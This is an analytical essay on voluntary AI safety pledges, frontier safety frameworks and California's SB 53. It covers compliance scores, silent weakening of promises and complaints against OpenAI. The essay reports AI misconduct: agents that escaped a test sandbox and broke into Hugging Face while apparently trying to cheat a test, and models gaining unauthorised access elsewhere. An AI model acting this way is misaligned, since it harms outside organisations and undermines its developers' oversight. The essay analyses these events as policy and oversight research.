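Rewards for reporting flaws show how a company can meet the literal terms of a promise with little effort. In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told a reporter that the rewards offered by Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment. However, they excluded important problems such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models altogether.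 Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have changed its programme by the end of 2024, or the scorers may have been more lenient.

### What predicts a high score

The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members scored 74% on average and other companies 41%, a gap of about ten points out of 30. Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%.

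These two results are largely the same, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing early did not by itself lead to a high score.

Seven companies received a point for taking part in a body that shares information about risks, and most of them qualified because they were members of the forum. The forum also published technical reports, partly to help companies follow their voluntary commitments. But the one or two points earned directly from membership can't account for a gap of ten points.

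A more likely explanation is that the members were the largest and most closely watched AI developers. Journalists, researchers and governments followed their models, so breaking a promise about AI would have done more damage to their reputations. They also had more staff to test models and write reports, and more reason to expect regulation. The scores are consistent with reputational pressure, differences in resources and anticipation of regulation.

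Apple is one of the best-known companies in the world and came last, so fame in general does not predict a high score. Apple had less time than the others, only about five months between signing and the cut-off. Among the companies with audio and image models, only Apple received no points for labelling the models' output.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already doing more of what they pledged. This would be a selection effect, but the opposite of the one in Responsible Care, which attracted chemical companies that were dirtier than average. Some later signatories also had little chance of scoring well, because every signatory pledged to protect model weights, including companies that mostly didn't develop models.

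### Undisclosed or undone?

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept the promise. The company may not have kept it, or may have kept it without publishing evidence. If 12 of the 16 companies had protected their weights well but only five had described how, the study would still have found 11 zeros. Researchers had the same problem when they searched for New York employers' bias audits.

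The likelier explanation for a zero depends on the commitment. Companies have good reason to keep details of their security from thieves, so a zero for protecting weights is weak evidence of how well a company protects them. Some companies still described their controls in general terms, so complete silence was not necessary. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on this commitment probably had no suitable programme or described theirs badly.

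The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, so a company that published none broke that commitment, unless it had released no model powerful enough for the pledge to cover. The researchers scored each company's main model as of the end of 2024 without checking whether the pledge covered it.

A point can also overstate what a company did. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received all three points for red-teaming, but Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reports that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, and that a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues could not take this into account because they used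 only company publications. In the first section's terms, most of their indicators measure adoption as a document, and some give indirect evidence of an internal process.

Asking companies directly does not solve the problem, because the answers also come from the companies. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories after a year, and six replied. It found evidence of red-teaming, labelling and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting. Wang's team disagreed with some of the companies' claims to have kept their promises. Meta, for instance, counted its public reports as information sharing, although anyone could already read them.

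### Did the pledge change anything?

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the pledge, and scored them only once, so even perfectly accurate scores for 2024 would not show what the pledge caused. If OpenAI would already have earned 22 points in June 2023, before the pledge, then the pledge could account for at most three of its 25 points. If it would have earned ten, the other 15 might be due to the pledge, but they might also be due to the company's growth, customer demand, or preparation for the EU's AI Act.

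A difference-in-differences study would need scores from before July 2023 and a group of companies that never signed. The French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's company xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments, but both made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so they would have been a suitable comparison group for less than a year. Companies have also removed or replaced many old web pages, which makes their earlier practices hard to reconstruct.

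The scores are still a useful test of whether signing predicts that a company will adopt the practices it promised. After more than 15 months, the companies that signed in 2023 had published evidence for just over half of the indicators on average, and that average includes points some of them received for practices that did not apply to them. Knowing only that a company had signed was therefore little help in predicting its conduct.

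### The accord of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general and is President Trump's preferred term. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the six highest scorers, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed it.

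Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, seems to have written most of the text. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft before the lunch and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Politico's sources said Huang and government officials also helped shape the text.

The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

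- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
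- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and states no penalty.

The accord followed a series of public failures. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Meta had reported an incident during testing, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures. The timing suggests that the companies wanted to repair their reputations or win political goodwill. Fear of an imminent federal law is a less likely motive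 because Trump opposed new safety rules, although the text does not rule out later legislation.

The government soon put more pressure on the companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration's AI task force told them in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates for implementing the accord. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

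By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

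### How the accord compares with the study's advice

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges define precisely their goal and what counts as meeting it. They also recommended targeting pledges at particular companies, or at companies with a particular role in the industry, and letting the public verify what each company has done.

The accord is more precise than the 2023 pledge in some ways, especially in its December dates. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December has a yes-or-no answer, unlike whether it has "empowered" a team. But the companies write their own minimum standards, and they promise only to "aim" for a board meeting, so they can miss the date without breaking the promise. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

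The 2026 accord is also better targeted. It deals only with training and deploying frontier models, while the 2023 commitments gave software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce almost the same duties as OpenAI. But all six signatories of the accord have the same obligations, including Nvidia, whose main business is chips. Wang and colleagues had recommended matching duties to each company's role, and cited a 2024 pledge against sexual deepfakes that gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations. The accord also does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, which is a larger gap.

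The accord's weakest point is public verification. The outside auditors should provide third-party verification, which the 2023 pledge did not require for most of its commitments. But they report to the company's board, and none of the terms that Mascellino and Stan describe requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The public may therefore know that a company has an auditor but not whether its controls work. Wang and colleagues suggested that, six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they had done about each commitment. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. Such a report is feasible, since Anthropic already has a web page that matches its earlier commitments to its actions, but a company's own account would not prove that it had kept its promises.

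The companies could therefore meet all five December commitments without changing or delaying any model. Responsible Care's outside audits had the same weakness. The accord goes further on paper because it requires the company to fix the problems its auditors identify, but outsiders will have trouble checking whether the company does so.

The accord's effects can be studied better than those of the 2023 pledge. Researchers could record the practices of the six signatories and of two companies that declined to sign, Microsoft and Amazon, then do so again in a year and compare the changes. Eight companies are too few for precise estimates, and Microsoft and Amazon may have declined for reasons that also affect their conduct. But if those two hired outside auditors at the same rate as the signatories, the accord would probably not be the reason the signatories hired theirs.

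### The case for pledges

The main advantage of a pledge is speed. Zuckerberg's idea for the accord came out of a state dinner the week before the signing, whereas the EU gave companies two years to prepare for the GDPR after passing it. But companies may take much longer to act than to sign. The accord had no dates until December, and the first deadline falls three months after the ceremony.

Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways to meet a commitment, pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk, and use one approach across several countries. Flexibility is useful when nobody yet knows the best way to test a model. A law requiring a particular test might force companies to keep using it after researchers find a better one.

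Supporters also see pledges as a trial run for law. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice. But the 2023 pledge included no way to record the results, which a trial needs to be useful. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found it highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfil the pledge, so a legislator would have learned little from it about which kinds of red-teaming worked. The accord's auditors could collect much better evidence, but it would help lawmakers only if companies shared it with them.

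### The case against

Critics doubt that companies will do expensive things without an obligation. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through, which amounts to a charge of symbolic compliance. The low scores on expensive practices are consistent with that charge but can't prove it, because some companies may have acted without publishing evidence.

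A company that intends to keep its promise may still struggle to do so if its rivals have made no promise. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are less likely to succeed when they require coordinated action. If an auditor finds a fault in a signatory's model and the signatory delays release by two months, Microsoft or Amazon can sell to its customers in the meantime. A law that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, as pollution rules did for pulp mills.

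The Federal Trade Commission's power to police deceptive statements covers only part of what the accord is meant to achieve. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a deception case, but one that hired a lenient auditor and ignored the findings might never say anything false. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." The accord provides for outside assessments but gives the assessors no power to delay a model.

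Wang and colleagues also warn that a pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. That may make a law seem less necessary. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord a start, but according to Basu, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the companies will have less reason to fear that breaking their promises would lead to a law, and so less reason to keep those promises.

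## Frontier safety frameworks, from pledge to legal duty

The White House pledges have stayed voluntary, so nobody can compare what companies did before and after a law required the same things. Safety frameworks come closer to allowing that comparison. Leading AI developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and more followed after the 2024 summit in Seoul. The EU made frameworks part of its AI rules from August 2025, and California has required the largest developers to publish and follow one since January 2026.

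A framework consists mainly of if-then promises. Anthropic's, for example, required the company to strengthen its protections against theft and misuse if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological or chemical weapons.

### The Seoul pledge

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR with introducing the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own in December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul pledge.

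Sixteen companies pledged in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. If they could not stay below them, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to explain later changes publicly. The pledge includes no penalty for breaking these promises.

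Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories published a framework, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, dates every version:

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework before 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| A first framework between 3 and 11 February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| A draft by the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
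| A first framework six days after the summit | Nvidia |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Half of the 20 signatories had a finished framework by the February 2025 deadline, and 12 have one now. Five first frameworks and xAI's draft appeared within nine days. This rush is good evidence that the pledge set the timing, just as the rush to rewrite privacy policies in May 2018 showed the influence of the GDPR. But no legal duty began in February 2025, so the companies were probably more concerned about arriving at a summit of governments and journalists with nothing to show than about the law.

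The law may still have played a part, since the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 and some companies may have been preparing for it. The pledge's influence was also uneven, because eight signatories never published the kind of framework they had promised. Of the six that published nothing at all, five are based outside the United States, and American and British campaigners may have less influence over them. But Cohere, G42 and Naver are also based outside the United States, and they did publish frameworks.

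### What the frameworks contained

Some companies published frameworks that left out commitments they had made in Seoul. According to METR, by December 2025 nine of the 12 published frameworks set capability thresholds, nine stated when the company would halt a model's release, and eight stated when it would halt development. Only six companies, 30% of the signatories, included all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

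*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter standard. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. Better frameworks are therefore possible, since each of these practices already appears in at least one company's framework. But no company has combined them all, and doing so might cost more than adopting any one framework.

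The gap between the median and this combined score was largest for governance, such as audits and board oversight (20% against 75%), and smallest for risk analysis (17% against 39%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still immature. Even so, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

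Most companies also scored close to zero on plans to look for risks they had not already identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which makes it hard to prove later that they broke a promise.

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also depend on the scorers' judgement and on a demanding comparison with industries that have managed risk for decades. They are not comparable with the scores for the 2023 White House pledges, which used different criteria. The scores are still a useful baseline because companies wrote these frameworks before California's law took effect. A higher median for the 2026 versions, scored in the same way, would suggest that the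 law had improved their content.

### What California and the EU require

*California SB 53* (2025) requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies that train such a model but have less revenue must publish a short report when they release it, but do not need a framework.

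In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code offers one way to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must do about safety and security. The Act's duties for these developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

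| | Seoul pledge | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Framework by February 2025 | Full framework, with limited redactions | A summary, if the public needs it to assess or reduce risk |
| Content | Thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop if safeguards fail | Ten topics, with standards chosen by the company | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, and forecasts of when a model will reach the next one |
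| Compliance | Promised | Required by law | Expected of signatories as a way to meet the AI Act |
| Changes | Public explanation | New text and a justification within 30 days | Changelog, and full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

SB 53 requires a company to keep its commitments but mostly lets the company choose them. The company must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal use of its own models, but the law does not set a threshold or specify how much testing is enough. The EU Code has stricter requirements for content but requires companies to make less of it public.

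This freedom gives companies a reason to write vaguely. In the inspection model used to study the GDPR, firms were more likely to neglect a requirement if inspectors had trouble proving a breach. SB 53 lets the company write the requirement itself, and a promise to "test as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike an easily checked promise to "run three named tests before release."

In the law's opening findings, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already established frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The law lets developers put the information about a new model in a "system card", the safety report that many of them already published.

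### Whether the law brought in new publishers

Zhu's study, which runs to September 2026, counts the same 12 companies as METR did in December 2025. By this count, none of the other eight signatories published a framework for severe risks after SB 53 took effect.

These firms may not have broken the law, since it is unclear whether any of them meets both the revenue and model size thresholds in SB 53. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral and IBM as signatories, but the Code's safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. If Mistral has such a model, it may have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it. New York's hiring law caused the same difficulty, because nobody could tell whether an employer that published nothing had a duty to publish.

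The law may also have kept companies from withdrawing their frameworks. Companies covered by SB 53 can't drop a framework when it becomes inconvenient, as they could if it were voluntary. A count of publishers can't show this effect, because if two of the 12 would otherwise have taken theirs down in 2026, the total would have stayed at 12 instead of falling to ten. We can't observe what those companies would have done without the law, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that reputational pressure and the Seoul pledge were enough to produce the first 12 frameworks.

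### New documents and revised promises

The law had a clearer effect on developers that already had frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions of these frameworks and counted the promises that each developer weakened, strengthened or added. Zhu also counted promises as weakened if the developer removed them or moved them to another document.

| Date | Developer and document | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
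|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | New document | | |
| December 2025 | xAI, revised and renamed framework | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Microsoft, revised framework | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| April 2026 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
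| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | New document | | |
| June 2026 | xAI, revised framework | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| July 2026 | Naver, version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Anthropic dated its new document 19 December 2025, and xAI dated its revision 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI also replaced the name "Risk Management Framework" with a title that used the law's phrase "Frontier Artificial Intelligence". The timing and wording suggest the companies were responding to the law.

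Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had not published new versions of their frameworks by September 2026. SB 53 requires covered companies to review their frameworks every year but to update them only "as appropriate", so an old framework is not necessarily a violation.

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added a Frontier Governance Framework. In December 2025, METR listed three risk areas for each company's original framework: biological and related weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Both new frameworks also cover loss of control over AI systems and harmful manipulation of people. They sort risks into tiers, as the EU Code requires, so the law probably added content.

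A company with two documents can also separate the promises it makes to satisfy regulators from those it makes to everyone else. Anthropic moved its plans for security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. In the original text, it expected independent reviews, sample-based audits of security controls and regular tests by well-known experts. In the compliance framework, it states more briefly that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. The promise may now carry more legal force, but it is less specific, so an auditor has less to check.

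Anthropic published four versions of its compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026. The company also published a list of changes, as it promises to do in the framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check whether the list is complete.

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, matching the yearly reviews that SB 53 and the EU Code both require. Its changelog gave the reason as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is only one promise by one company, but the explanation makes the cause unusually clear. The change resembles the response to India's CSR law, when companies that had been spending more than the law required cut their spending towards the legal minimum.

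Meta added far more promises than any other developer in the table, although it had declined to sign the EU Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Companies that signed could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, and SB 53 also gave it a reason to cover more topics. But its previous framework was more than a year old, so it might have written a longer one anyway.

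### How Zhu counted silent changes

If a company can rewrite its framework, the public needs to know when its promises change. Zhu tested whether a reader could learn of such changes from the company's own explanation, such as a changelog or a blog post.

Zhu's unit is a single commitment, such as a promise to run a certain test. A change to a commitment is material if it affects at least one of six things:

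- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly it binds the company, for instance "will" or "may"
- what the company must disclose
- what happens as a result of a test

Each material change falls into one of three groups. A change is announced if the firm explains that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, disclosed that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models above its high-risk threshold. A change is partly announced if the firm's explanation mentions the subject but not how the commitment changed. Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds, but did not mention that one of them no longer included the example of AI progress doubling in speed.

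A change is silent if the explanation does not mention it. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. The second version had only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

Zhu calculates two rates:

**strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes**

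**lenient rate = silent / all material changes**

Eight revisions came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. For the partly announced changes, about a third of the total, the company told readers roughly where to look but not what had changed. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 30% (118 of 392).

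Longer explanations did not necessarily identify more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but omitted 58 of 86 material changes on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and omitted 48%, the lowest rate on that reading. The clearest explanation was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion. Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

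Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure covers 12 revisions, including four that xAI made without explanation, and excludes 173 new commitments. If those are included, the share falls to about 48%. A new commitment can give the company more discretion, so not every addition strengthens a framework, but it would be misleading to call the revised frameworks as a whole "75% weaker".

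Companies were also less open about weakening promises than about strengthening them, though the gap was large only on the strict reading. On that reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, in which organisations display the parts of their formal structure that look responsible. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies usually mentioned the subject of a weakened promise but described the change vaguely.

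### Silence before and after SB 53

On the strict reading, silent changes did not become less common after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, although the law requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework. The rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it.

Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from this. Even if the 392 changes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. They are not independent, because one vague explanation from a company can leave dozens of changes unclear.

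The companies also differ between the two periods. OpenAI appears only before the law, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after it. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison leaves out four redlined revisions that Anthropic published in 2026. Including them would lower the later rate, though probably not by much. The one Zhu examined closely had only five material changes, and adding it would reduce the rate from 67% to 66%.

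The coding is another weakness. A Claude model did the first round, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and other AI models repeated parts of the work, but no other person coded the changes independently. Claude is also made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

The AI coders agreed closely on whether a change was material, but less on whether a company had announced it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of them scored 0.59 and 0.60 against the final codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate was more stable than the lenient rate when Zhu re-examined the disputed changes, falling from 67% to 64% while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

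The rate also depends on the unit counted. If a company rewrites a section containing five promises and describes the rewrite in one sentence, the study may count four or five silent changes. When Zhu counted document sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. There is also no comparison with other regulated documents, such as privacy policies, to show whether 64% is unusually high.

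Given these limits, the study can't show that SB 53 made companies more secretive. It does show that companies with a duty to justify changes still left many of them unmentioned. The law's wording allows this, because a company can explain in general terms why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list.

xAI is a more direct test, because it published no explanation that Zhu could find for any of its revisions. The June 2026 revision came after SB 53 took effect and made 44 material changes. Among other things, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a certain test. This may conflict with the duty to publish a justification within 30 days, but Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law. The statute does not define "material", and it applies the word to the framework as a whole rather than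 to each promise.

### Promises to stop

A promise to delay or withhold a dangerous model would change a developer's conduct more than any other promise, and it would also require the greatest sacrifice. Several developers have loosened such promises.

Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause training whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, it changed this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training in some cases until stronger security was in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 promised a delay only when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. The company said it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own.

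Other developers also made their promises depend more on their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another company released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. In April 2026, Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", although it still requires strong evidence that the mitigations work.

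Competition explains these five changes better than SB 53 does. The law could have encouraged companies to promise less, since they may have to pay for breaking a promise, but three of the five changes came before it took effect. Across all 12 revisions, weakening changes made up 78% of the changes to existing promises before the law took effect and 72% after. The companies' own wording also supports competition as the explanation.

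Pollution rules eased the same problem for pulp mills by binding every mill. SB 53, by contrast, requires each AI developer to explain how it will respond to dangerous capabilities, but not to promise that it will pause development. A developer with a strict promise must therefore keep it even while a rival with a looser one continues developing.

### The first complaint under SB 53

The law's duty to comply faced its first public test within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people cause significant harm through hacking.

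The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

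OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

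The disagreement is partly about how to interpret one sentence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the same documents ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's defence is stronger against SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about compliance than against the separate duty to comply with its framework. The ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect what OpenAI said about the model if it sincerely misread its framework. The duty to comply has no such exception, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. Stelling and colleagues had noted before the law took effect that it was unclear what would count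 as a violation.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *Fortune* next reported on the dispute seven months later, and there was still no official finding. The state sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents.

### Missing risk tiers

The second dispute concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which the company wrote for regulators. The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

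In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

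OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This suggests that the newer document may not have changed how the company tests its models, which would make it symbolic compliance.

OpenAI may instead have assigned the tiers without publishing them, perhaps recording them in the reports that signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office. In that case it would have carried out the internal process but might still have broken SB 53, which requires a public summary of assessments made under the framework. Or it may have considered the older assessments equivalent. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

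Even without a penalty, the law changed what a watchdog could do. Before 2026, the Midas Project could have embarrassed OpenAI by pointing out a broken promise. Now it can also argue that the company broke the law and ask the attorney general to act. The privacy group noyb gained influence over website owners in a similar way, but many owners fixed their problems within months. OpenAI had a safety report ready for each new model but still left out the tiers seven months after the first complaint. One difference is that noyb's targets knew European regulators had already issued large fines, while no developer had yet seen California enforce SB 53.

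### What outsiders cannot see

The law may have changed conduct in ways that the public can't observe. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

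The EU's AI Office receives still more information, because signatories of the Code must give it their complete frameworks and a report on each model before they put the model on the market. They must also review whether they have followed their framework and record the reasons for any failure. The AI Office could use these records to compare companies' promises with their tests, which researchers cannot do from public documents.

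California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027. It will combine the reports and omit company names, so readers may learn how many critical incidents the state reviewed, but not which developers reported them or whether those developers had followed their frameworks.

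## OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face

California keeps AI developers' incident reports confidential, but the public learned about one failure at OpenAI within days. In July 2026, the company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. AI agents, programs that use a model to do long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat on the test.

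### From disclosure to lawsuit

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It did not know who was responsible but had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company received its first security alert on 19 July and discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Rob Bonta filed in November, instead alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. On either account, OpenAI admitted its role only after Hugging Face had gone public, so it had little prospect of keeping the matter quiet.

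| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Begins stopping the tests | |
| 21 July | Discloses its role | |
| 24 July | Promises a technical report | AI executives demand details |
| 29 July | Names its outside investigators | |
| 7 August | Pauses some work on its Astra model | |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week training pause and a new monitoring rule | |
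| 21 August | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 | |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report | METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| Early September | | Bonta's investigation becomes public |
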